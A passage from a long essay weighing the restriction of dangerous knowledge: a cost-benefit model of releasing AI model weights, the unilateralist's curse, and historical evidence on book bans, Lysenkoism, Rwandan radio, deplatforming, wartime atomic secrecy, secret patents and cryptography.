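The last column gives the share of input combinations, within Commey's chosen ranges, in which each policy is best. Commey states that these shares carry no probability, so the figure for safeguarded release does not mean it has a 44 per cent chance of being right. The inputs are illustrative, and the shares change a great deal when he moves the ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent with wide ones, where it nearly ties with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent. In the remaining 92 per cent of narrow combinations and 68 per cent of wide ones, the best policy ends with public weights. Some winning margins are also very small. The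 defender-first window won 642 combinations, 118 of them by less than 0.01 units of welfare, compared with a median winning margin of 0.227 across all combinations.

Controlled access comes out best in 2.5 per cent of input combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the highest. The adversaries' relative speed matters less, with the share for controlled access falling from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 per cent in the fastest. This weakens a common argument for publishing weights, that serious adversaries will get the capability anyway, because even when they will, how much damage everyone else would do can matter more.

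The results also depend heavily on the assumed benefits of openness. At the baseline, safeguarded open weights produce more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access, 0.34 against 0.08. Commey scales these advantages up and down but always ranks the policies' benefits in the same order. Controlled access wins 31.5 per cent of combinations when the advantages are smallest and 6.5 per cent when they are largest. If hosted models deliver most of the same benefits, restriction should therefore do much better than the table suggests. Commey also keeps the discount rate at 0.35, so a harm five years away counts for about a sixth as much as the same harm today.

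Default safeguards do reasonably well even though sophisticated users can remove them. At the baseline, they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's protective value to defenders by 13 per cent. Neither figure comes from an experiment, but the reasoning is sound, because safeguards may still stop people who lack the skill to remove them.

The model assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, which would be false if a single leak reached everybody at once. It also treats access as all or nothing, although a substitute may be good at finding flaws but bad at writing patches. Finally, the planner must put a value on catastrophe before starting the calculation, and the model includes no method for choosing it. For a capability that could kill millions, this value alone could decide the ranking.

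### Working out the value of a head start

Commey also gives a formula for the defender-first window that anyone can check by hand. Early access does not protect a hospital until its staff have used the model to find flaws and installed the fixes. A window therefore works only if deployment comes before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, *s* the adversary's substitution rate and *t* the length of the window in years. The probability of success is

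P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defender would win the race if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose *s* is 3 a year, so the adversary needs four months on average, and the window also lasts four months, so *t* is 1/3. Four months is the short end of the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK's AI Security Institute measured between closed and open models on cyber tasks, though such a lag is not the same as an adversary's waiting time. With *m* at 2.5, Commey's baseline, a defender takes almost five months on average and P is about 0.38. With *m* at 6, a defender takes two months on average and P is about 0.63.

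Lengthening the window helps much less. Doubling it to eight months while *m* stays at 2.5 raises P only to 0.44, and no window can raise it above 0.45. A slow defender usually fails because the adversary finishes first, not because the window closes. In Commey's own, more extreme example, with *m* at 0.5 and *s* at 4, a full year's head start succeeds 11 per cent of the time. A laboratory would often do better to spend money on engineers at small hospitals than on postponing the release.

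The formula assumes that both waiting times are exponential and independent, the rates stay constant, every fix works, and no selected defender leaks the model. The last assumption is doubtful for the reason Mill gave about the clergy's forbidden books. If leaks open another route for the adversary at a rate of one a year, *s* rises to 4, and even the faster defenders' chance falls from 0.63 to 0.58. P also describes one representative defender, but an attacker may need to find only one hospital that has not finished.

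A constant *m* also conflicts with what Arora and colleagues found about vendors. If defenders treat the release date as a deadline, a shorter window may make them work faster, in which case the formula underrates short windows. Nobody has measured how strongly AI companies' early users respond to such deadlines.

### When one holder's mistake is enough

Each of these models has one decision-maker, but several people often hold the same dangerous knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models what happens when any of them can release it alone. Every holder wants what is best for everyone and makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether release would do good. If release would do harm, the most optimistic holder decides the outcome, because one release is enough. The more holders there are, the more likely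 it is that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits.

If each of *N* holders has a probability *p* of wrongly judging publication safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 10 per cent chance of error each, this is 41 per cent for five holders and 65 per cent for ten. The chance is lower if the holders tend to make the same mistakes, as scientists who trained together and read the same papers may. If five holders always err together, it stays at 10 per cent.

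The curse also affects substitution rates. If five laboratories could each publish an adequate substitute, and each does so at a rate of 0.6 a year, an adversary who relies on such releases has a substitution rate, *s*, of 3 a year. If one laboratory holds back, *s* falls only to 2.4. Commey counts rivals' releases among the routes to a substitute, which is reasonable for a laboratory that cannot influence its rivals. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each laboratory can use the others as an excuse, and all of them publish something that none would have published alone. This advice suits a regulator or professional body better than a lone developer, whose restraint may achieve very little.

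Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence where that is safe. They can also require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, two holders should each act only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 times the typical size of their errors, and with four holders, the threshold rises to 1.0 times. A third option is to defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If they cannot safely communicate, each can imagine how the others would vote and follow the imagined result. The principle limits only what people do, so they remain free to disagree.

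Deference also leads to mistakes, by the same arithmetic, because a group in which anyone can block an action will block too many good ones. Suppose a journal publishes a sensitive paper only if all five reviewers agree, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe paper dangerous. The journal will then reject 41 per cent of safe papers. A majority vote protects against both kinds of mistake much better than a rule that lets anyone publish or one that lets anyone veto.

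Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection themselves, which is that much progress began with people who ignored what most of their contemporaries thought. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a web forum, quotes an early draft in which they admitted that their principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. The reply argues that dissenters already face punishment, loss of funding and pressure from friends, so a general rule of deference would suppress still more of what people ought to know. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the unsuccessful ones. They also accept that the curse may have done some good in overly obedient ages by offsetting part of that obedience.

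The two sides disagree less about weapons than they appear to. The forum reply agrees that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it doubts that well-meaning people cause much of the danger there. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains why the need for caution depends on the field. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on even if rivals would hesitate, because years of trials lie ahead and someone will probably catch the problem. The curse is serious where no later check exists, and he names rare catastrophes, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. If someone published the toxin recipe or the hacking model's weights, nobody could catch the mistake afterward. Galileo's readers, by contrast, could check his claims and reject them, so deferring to the Church would have sacrificed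 a great deal and prevented very little harm.

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is a harder case. A vote among the officials who had access to the papers would presumably have gone against him, though Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate might have supported him. But outsiders cannot vote on secret documents unless someone shows them the documents first. Ellsberg could have imagined how they would vote, but the decision would then have rested on his own judgement, which the rule is supposed to check.

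## Historical and statistical studies of banned opinions

Researchers have measured the effects of bans on opinions better than they have measured the inputs to Commey's model. Some of the studies cover centuries, but they don't all measure the same outcome. A ban may change how many people come across an idea, how many believe it, how much violence follows, or how much good scholarship a country produces. The Catholic Church's long campaign against heretical books had quite different effects on printing, astronomy and Italian universities.

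### The Index of Prohibited Books

The University of Paris issued the first formal list of forbidden books in 1544, and Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman one in 1559. The Roman list condemned about 1,000 writings. According to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2018), more than half contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers objected strongly, and in 1564 a papal commission published a revised Index with general rules for controlling the press. Catholics could not lawfully read, own, translate or print a listed book. The last edition appeared in 1948, according to EBSCO's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*, and in 1966 the Church declared the Index a historical document.

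Enforcement varied widely. Venetian officials searched the customs house, shops and storehouses, fined dealers and burned what they found. Readers could be excommunicated or lose property. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) points out that some authors fared much better than their books. The Church listed the poet John Barclay in 1608 for mocking Jesuit schools, but he later moved to Rome at the pope's invitation and went on publishing. The philosopher Giordano Bruno, however, was burned at the stake in 1600.

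The Church also had little power abroad. France and most of Germany never accepted the Roman Index, and the Spanish Inquisition kept its own index. When theologians in Paris banned a book, printers in Lyon or Holland could print and sell it instead. The New York Review of Books reports that librarians in Oxford used the Index as a guide to the Protestant scholarship worth buying.

### Copernicus and Galileo

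In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published *De revolutionibus*, which put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. The Church did not act against it until 1616, after Galileo had begun arguing in public about how to read the Bible in the light of astronomy. That year the Congregation of the Index called the earth's motion false and suspended the book "until corrected". The Church needed good astronomy for its calendar, so the Congregation did not want to destroy the book. An internal report recommended making Copernicus's statements about the moving earth sound hypothetical, and in 1620 the Congregation issued about a dozen changes for owners to make by hand.

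The historian Owen Gingerich later examined nearly every surviving sixteenth-century copy of *De revolutionibus* to see which owners had made the required corrections. *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* (Gingerich, 1981) reports that 33 of about 400 copies now in Europe carried them. Gingerich traced where the copies had been in 1620 and concluded that owners had corrected about 60 per cent of those in Italy and relatively few elsewhere. He found no corrected copies in Spain or Portugal. One exception to this pattern is a Jesuit college's copy in Poznań, which carries every correction, according to PCPS-CE. Galileo crossed out the offending words in his own copy so lightly that he could still read them.

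Gingerich thinks the Church's correction of Copernicus's book mainly publicized it, but that Galileo's trial in 1633 did much more harm. The Inquisition forced Galileo to renounce the claim that the earth moves, banned his *Dialogue* and confined him to his house for the rest of his life. Galileo still had his next book printed in Leiden, beyond the Inquisition's reach. But Gingerich thinks the trial discouraged scientific inquiry throughout Catholic Europe and ruined creative science in Italy for generations. Copernican astronomy survived because people in Protestant countries kept working on it, but Italy may have lost the people who would have developed it further.

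### Counting books and scholars

Becker and colleagues tested whether the lists kept authors out of print. They matched 2,118 banned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed between 1452 and 1650. They compared how often banned and unbanned authors appeared in print before and after each list, in cities within 500 kilometres of where it was issued. The comparison controls for lasting differences between authors and between cities, and for changes over time that affected everyone.

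After the Paris list of 1544, the chance that a banned author appeared in print in a given city in a given decade fell by 1.5 percentage points, or 23 per cent. The lists of Louvain, Venice and Parma also had clear effects, but Becker and colleagues found no detectable effect from the Portuguese list. They suspect that Spanish printers, many of them within 500 kilometres of Lisbon, were already avoiding heretical authors because of the Inquisition. Bans generally worked better near the issuing city and within its political borders.

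A fall of 23 per cent is a real effect but far from complete suppression, and it may be somewhat overstated. If printers replaced banned authors with permitted ones, the ban increased printing in the comparison group and so widened the gap between the two groups. In the results that were statistically significant, printers who had published books that were later banned also became 30 to 50 per cent less likely to print anything at all after the list appeared.

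Blasutto and de la Croix collected the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750 and counted each one's publications in modern library catalogues. The median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749, while the European median hardly changed. Censorship also fell most heavily on the best-known authors, since the scholars the Church censored in the early periods had far more publications than the rest.

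One model separates the effect of censorship from Italy's other troubles. In it, authors learn from the previous generation's books, and printers choose between compliant and revolutionary work. Censoring 18 per cent of revolutionary books reduces the share of authors producing them from 52 to 29 per cent over two centuries. The model estimates that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher, which is not the same as 43 per cent more books. About half of the effect comes from talented people moving into safe subjects. Italy's falling income explains only about a quarter as much as censorship does.

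Threats to people also harmed science. *Science under Inquisition* (Dewitte, Drago and colleagues, 2023) used biographies of 11,550 notable Europeans to estimate how the Roman Inquisition, founded in 1542, affected careers. In its model, 10.6 per cent of notable Italians became scientists under the Inquisition, and 13.9 per cent would have done so without it. Some scientists fled, which also left fewer teachers for the next generation. Niccolò Buccella, a surgeon from Padua who dissected corpses with his students, left in 1571 under threat of arrest.

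These estimates are for a hypothetical Italy, so they depend heavily on the models. *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth* (Cabello, 2024) makes a more direct comparison between neighbouring cities. The Dutch-speaking Low Countries revolted against Spain in 1566, and the course of the war split them into a Protestant north and a Spanish-controlled south. The number of notable scientists per head then fell sharply on the southern side of the new border. Cabello acknowledges that most historians now doubt that the Catholic reaction harmed science. He also notes that Catholic rulers banned books, restricted foreign study and prosecuted heretics at about the same time, which makes it hard to say how much the book bans contributed.

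He thinks the Church's campaign as a whole achieved its aim, stopping the spread of Protestantism and even reversing it in places. But armies were responsible for much of that success, and nobody has isolated the effect of the Index.

### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

The Soviet government protected a false doctrine by banning criticism of it. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on traits they acquired from their surroundings. He promised quick improvements in harvests, and Stalin backed him. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed Lysenko. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

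The Soviet Union formally banned genetics in August 1948, when Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. This ended the debate. Universities stopped teaching genetics, officials closed laboratories, and many biologists lost their jobs or recanted. The ban loosened after Stalin's death in 1953, and some geneticists found shelter in institutes run by physicists and chemists. Lysenko kept his influence until 1965.

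The Lysenko case is the clearest modern support for Mill's first premise. Officials were certain but wrong, and they punished the people best able to tell them so. The errors also affected farming, because farms adopted Lysenko's methods while local managers had good reason not to report poor results. The damage is much harder to quantify, because collectivisation, war and drought also hurt Soviet harvests, and the state was imprisoning scientists in other fields too.

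Soviet officials planned a similar meeting in 1949 to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois, but cancelled it, probably because they needed physicists to build an atomic bomb. Soviet physicists went on to win Nobel Prizes, while Soviet genetics took decades to recover. The comparison is rough because the two fields differed in other ways, but it is about as close to an experiment as this case allows.

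### Radio and killing in Rwanda

Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) began broadcasting in Rwanda in 1993 and spread hatred of the Tutsi minority. During the genocide of 1994, in which Hutu extremists and their followers killed at least half a million people, its presenters encouraged the killing and sometimes read out the names and locations of people to hunt. Its propaganda resembled the poisoned-water doctrine, but the names and locations were closer to instructions, since no rebuttal would have protected people once their hiding places had been broadcast.

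David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much the radio station RTLM added to the killing in Rwanda. The country's hills block radio signals, so some villages could hear RTLM while otherwise similar villages nearby could not. He compared them using records of how many people in each village faced prosecution for genocide. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 per cent of the participation in violence, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect on militia violence spread to neighbouring villages, including ones with poor reception.

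Earlier, in 2007, the political scientist Scott Straus had concluded that the station had only marginal and conditional effects. Most of the convicted perpetrators he interviewed described face-to-face pressure from neighbours and local leaders rather than orders from a radio. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since an effect of 10 per cent leaves 90 per cent to other causes, and a man recruited by his neighbour may not know that the neighbour had been listening. But signal strength does not measure who listened, and Yanagizawa-Drott's figure depends on the assumption that, after adjusting for factors such as distance to roads and towns, hills affected violence only through radio reception.

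Neither man studied a ban. American officials considered jamming the station in May 1994 but decided against it, citing cost and legal objections, so nobody knows whether silencing it would have kept those 51,000 people from taking part. The Rwandan authorities would not have silenced it, because its backers included people close to the government that organised the killing. Rwanda is good evidence that speech can contribute to mass violence before anyone has time to answer it, but there is little evidence that a national censor would have stopped the violence there.

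### Nazi material in Germany after 1945

The Allies dissolved the Nazi Party in 1945 and ordered libraries and shops to remove Nazi and militarist books. West Germany kept up the restrictions, and in 1952 its constitutional court banned the Socialist Reich Party, a neo-Nazi party that had won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony. The criminal code forbids distributing Nazi propaganda and displaying Nazi symbols, with exceptions such as for teaching, art and research. Since 1994 it has also expressly prohibited Holocaust denial.

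No Nazi party has come near national power in Germany since the postwar bans, but the bans are not the only reason. Germany had also lost a war, been occupied, seen its leaders tried and then grown rich. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, found that Germans who grew up under the Nazi regime were still markedly more antisemitic in surveys from 1996 and 2006 than people born earlier or later. Half a century of bans had therefore not undone what they learned as children. Later generations were less antisemitic, perhaps because the bans kept propaganda from them, but better schooling would have had the same effect.

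The bans also did not prevent support for the wider far right. The National Democratic Party entered several state parliaments in the 1960s, and Alternative for Germany, which stands well to the right of the old conservatives but is not a Nazi party, won about a fifth of the national vote in February 2025.

*Mein Kampf* provides a small test of moving from restriction to contestation. The state of Bavaria held the copyright and used it to prevent new German editions, although people could buy old copies. After the copyright expired at the end of 2015, the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published an edition with thousands of critical notes. It sold about 85,000 copies in its first year, and the institute reported no sign that it had revived Hitler's ideas. The release changed less than headlines suggested, because the new edition included historians' corrections and readers who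 wanted the text without them could already find it online.

Germany extended its restrictions to social media with the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which took full effect in January 2018. Large platforms had to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, or risk fines of up to 50 million euros for systematic failures. Critics expected companies to delete lawful posts too, because the law had no penalty for removing too much. Counts of removals cannot show whether this happened, partly because companies often deleted posts under their own rules instead. European Union rules replaced most of the law in 2024.

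Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, studied Germany's Network Enforcement Act by comparing places where many people followed the far right on social media with places where few did. After the law, posts about refugees became less inflammatory. Attacks on refugees fell by about 1 per cent for each standard deviation of local far-right social media use, but there was little sign that attitudes to refugees had changed. The law may therefore have reduced attacks by making it harder for violent people to organise, rather than by changing anyone's views. The effect on crime is small, and the estimate assumes that the two kinds of places would have followed similar trends without the law.

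### China's Instagram block

On 29 September 2014, the third day of sit-in protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland, presumably to keep out photographs of the protests. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used posts with location data to study what users did next. Overall use of Instagram in China fell, as the researchers confirmed in an interview with the Open Technology Fund, which supports work against internet censorship.

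But the study estimated that 53 per cent of previously active users, or between 8 and 16 million people, got round the block and kept using Instagram, according to a summary by Lantern, a maker of circumvention software. They used tools such as virtual private networks, which route a user's traffic through another country. One of these apps rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China in a single day. These tools also opened sites that China had blocked for years, and the number of new Twitter accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent that day.

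Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People wanted their photographs back, and some then came across political news they had never looked for, so the effect does not require anger at the government. A public emergency can have a similar effect because people follow the news more closely. In *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found this during the pandemic.

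The block therefore cut off nearly half of Instagram's active users, the people the censors most needed to keep away from the photographs, but it also gave millions of others access to far more than Instagram. The data cover what people could reach and whom they followed, but not whether they changed their minds. Randomised trials of uncensored access address that question more directly.

### Removing accounts after 6 January 2021

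After supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed Trump and about 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) followed a panel of more than 500,000 active American users. It compared users who had followed the removed accounts with users who had not, before 6 January and after 12 January. Misinformation fell among both the removed users and their followers. The number of people in the panel sharing material from QAnon, the conspiracy movement that worried Huemer, fell from about 650 to about 200 in two weeks.

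Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway. The riot embarrassed some people, the election dispute was ending, and many users Twitter had not removed left on their own. McCabe and colleagues therefore do not claim to know how large the effect of the removals was. Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation* says only that platforms may be able to partly control misinformation.

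Twitter's data also cannot show what happened on other sites, which Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined in several studies. When Reddit closed a large forum for Trump supporters, some members rebuilt it on their own website. The new site attracted fewer people and posts, but the members who moved wrote in more hostile language. When Parler, a small network popular with the American right, went offline in January 2021, its users spent more time on similar networks, and their total activity on such sites did not fall. Closing one small site among several therefore achieved little, whereas removal from a very large one cut people off from a general audience.

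*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) examines 165 bans of 101 well-known people. It measures public interest through Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages, which avoids the problem of following people from site to site. A year after a ban, searches were 63 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and Wikipedia visits were 43 per cent lower. On this evidence, banning a famous troublemaker usually does not make that person more famous. But the study does not measure changes in belief, and the few followers who remain may be the most dangerous.

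### The bans that left no trace

Most educated people have heard of Galileo, but hardly anyone can name an author whom the Index silenced. Suppose a censor bans a hundred pamphlets and destroys eighty so thoroughly that no copy or mention survives. A historian who studies the other twenty will conclude that bans always fail. They will probably also conclude that censors mostly suppress truths, because later generations had more reason to preserve the pamphlets that turned out to be right.

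A complete list of what the censors banned corrects part of this bias. Becker and colleagues started with 2,118 authors, many of whom only specialists recognise, so their data include successful bans as well as failed ones. The main analysis, however, covers only authors with at least 25 recorded editions. Lowering the minimum to ten gives similar results, but both versions would omit a preacher whose only pamphlet was stopped at the printer's shop.

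Books that scholars were afraid to write are even harder to count. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician of the seventeenth century, gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law. Among the Italian scholars whom the economists Blasutto and de la Croix studied, the share with a banned book fell from 11 per cent in 1470–1539 to 5 per cent in 1680–1749. The Church may have relaxed, or scholars like Ricci may have learned what to avoid. Bans would decline in either case, so the economists needed a model to estimate what Italy had lost.

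The same bias affects research on the internet. Hobbs and Roberts could measure the Instagram block because it was sudden and interrupted a daily habit for millions of people. If a government blocks a site before many people have started using it, few will miss it and no surge in downloads will follow. China blocked Twitter in 2009, and Lantern reports an estimate that just before the Instagram block, only about 0.026 per cent of the country's internet users were on Twitter.

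## Case histories of secrecy over technical knowledge

Historians can assess technical secrecy more easily than bans on opinions, because a technical secret is often a single measurement, sequence or design. Once the archives open, they can check whether the other side had it and, if not, what it did without it. One of the best-documented cases began with physicists who had no legal power to enforce secrecy.

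### The physicists who censored themselves

Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to stop colleagues from publishing research on uranium fission. Chemists in Germany had just discovered that the uranium nucleus could be split, and Szilard feared that each split nucleus might release enough neutrons to split others, starting a chain reaction that could lead to a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first request with "Nuts!" He doubted that a chain reaction would work, and he considered publication basic to scientific morality. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the episode from the physicists' letters and later interviews.

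In March the Columbia group found that fission releases neutrons, and German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the group's papers. Szilard's friends then sent telegrams proposing a wider scheme of managed access to research papers. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised to support the scheme.

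Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing the same experiments, refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the pact. He also doubted that the manuscripts would stay out of Germany. A news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the main result, which made the pact look broken before it began. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official 1945 account, blames his refusal on a letter that one group had sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined.

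Joliot's team published its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission on 22 April 1939. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office about it, and a British physicist warned his own government. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. One team's decision to publish was enough to make the finding public, as Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse would predict.

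The second attempt went better. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940, and that spring Columbia persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a reactor. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realising it, predicted the easiest route to a bomb. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then set up a committee to review potentially sensitive papers for the journals. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April, while Weart dates it to about the start of June. Editors sent the papers to Breit, who circulated them to the committee and reported its decisions. He expected to publish the withheld work eventually, with its original date, so that the authors would get credit.

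The carbon measurement was probably the most valuable thing they withheld. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and turned to a rare substitute that was always in short supply. Weart thinks publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German project had other troubles, including a low priority from 1942, so it is hard to say how much the measurement mattered. Secrecy also hurt the Allies, because the British lacked the American result and thought carbon an unlikely choice too.

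The scheme had no legal force, but conditions were unusually favorable. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and France was falling to Germany as Breit wrote his letters. According to Smyth, the scheme was still nominally in effect in June 1945, though by then most of the physicists were doing war work and it received few papers.

### What the silence told Moscow

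Anyone who read the journals could see that papers were missing. TIME reported during the war that American science had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

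Flerov's inference was right but probably changed little, although people often tell this story as proof that secrecy reveals what it is meant to hide. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already called for military work on atomic energy more than a year earlier. Soviet intelligence also had better sources than the journals. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising a history by David Holloway, reports that Soviet researchers learned of the American and German programmes from a *New York Times* article in 1940. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. The Wilson Center attributes the small Soviet programme that began in late 1942 or early 1943 to pressure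 from scientists and to intelligence reports.

Flerov could tell from the missing papers that a project existed, which in Bostrom's terms is an idea, but he could not learn the carbon measurement from them, which is data. Soviet scientists did not at first take carbon seriously.

Espionage also supplied data, though not all of it was useful. Klaus Fuchs, a physist on the British and American bomb projects, gave the Soviet Union key information about the design of the atomic bomb. He also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which were wrong. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway describes evidence from Russian archives that Soviet scientists pursued one of them in vain until early 1954. Fuchs had included an idea that later proved central, but the Soviet designers did not see its importance, and neither did the Americans until 1951. The first Soviet hydrogen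 bomb, tested in August 1953, was an original design. Although nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the stolen papers, they did harm by starting Soviet interest in such weapons.

### Information that was born secret

After World War II, it was unclear what physicists could publish. APS News (2024) describes letters from 1946 in which three physicists discussed whether it was time to publish the withheld results. That same year, another group submitted a book on fission to McGraw-Hill and ran into what Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* calls a murky legal situation. The group insisted that any physicist in any country could work out the book's contents from Smyth's report and the recent literature.

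In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a category called restricted data. It covered information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them and using that material for power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it until the government releases it, even if that person is a private citizen working from public sources. A revision in 1954 opened much of the reactor technology to industry and allies.

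The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restrained Britain, an ally, more than it restrained the Soviet Union. It cut Britain off from American nuclear information, even though British scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb. Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. The Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained information about the American bomb, had already tested one in August 1949.

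In 1964, the government laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how much secrecy still protected the design of nuclear weapons. It asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. Three took part, two at a time, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. The experiment suggests that twenty years of secrecy had not kept the basic design out of reach of a government with good physicists. But the participants built nothing, and they did not have to obtain nuclear material, which is the harder task for most countries.

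The main court test of the Atomic Energy Act came in 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*. Howard Morland, a journalist, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He had no access to secret documents and relied on public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court to block publication, and Judge Robert Warren did so in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, and he feared that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

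The prior restraint lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. The lawsuit also confirmed to foreign readers that Morland was roughly right, which his article alone could not have done. Nobody has shown that any country used the article to build a hydrogen bomb, though such use would be difficult to trace.

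### The price of secret patents

These cases are better evidence of what secrecy kept from adversaries than of the harm it did at home. The main quantitative evidence of that harm comes from patents. Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) examines about 11,000 American patent applications that the Patent Office placed under secrecy orders during the Second World War. The orders were concentrated in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An inventor under an order could not receive the patent, describe the invention to others or apply for protection abroad.

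The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders when the war ended. This made the study possible, because economists normally cannot examine inventions that remain secret. Gross compared how firms' patenting changed in technical classes where they had received orders and in those where they had not. He also examined what later inventors did with the formerly secret inventions.

Firms shifted their patenting away from the affected classes, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, some fifteen years after most of the orders had ended. Secrecy also held back the commercial use of the inventions and reduced the later work that built on them. The orders appear to have worked while they were in force, because the technology stayed out of public view.

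Part of the measured loss may come from firms that kept inventing after a patent was frozen but held the results as trade secrets. Military purchasing also collapsed in 1945, which could have pushed firms out of the same fields. Even so, firms did not return when the secrecy orders ended, which matters for anyone planning a temporary restriction. Gross's results show that the programme did more harm than a delay of a few years, but not whether it was worthwhile, because he does not estimate the value of the security gained.

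### Cryptography outgrows its guardians

Governments once did almost all research on codes. In 1976 the Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The next year an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned an engineering society that papers on cryptography might violate arms-export rules. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's researchers took legal advice and presented their work anyway.

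In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, but withdrew it within months after he protested publicly. In 1981 a study group that included Davida proposed a compromise in which authors would voluntarily send their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) before publication. Davida dissented. The NSA could not enforce its advice, and anyone with a copy of a paper could release it anyway. In 1989 Xerox agreed at the NSA's request not to publish a paper on encryption by one of its researchers, but somebody gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

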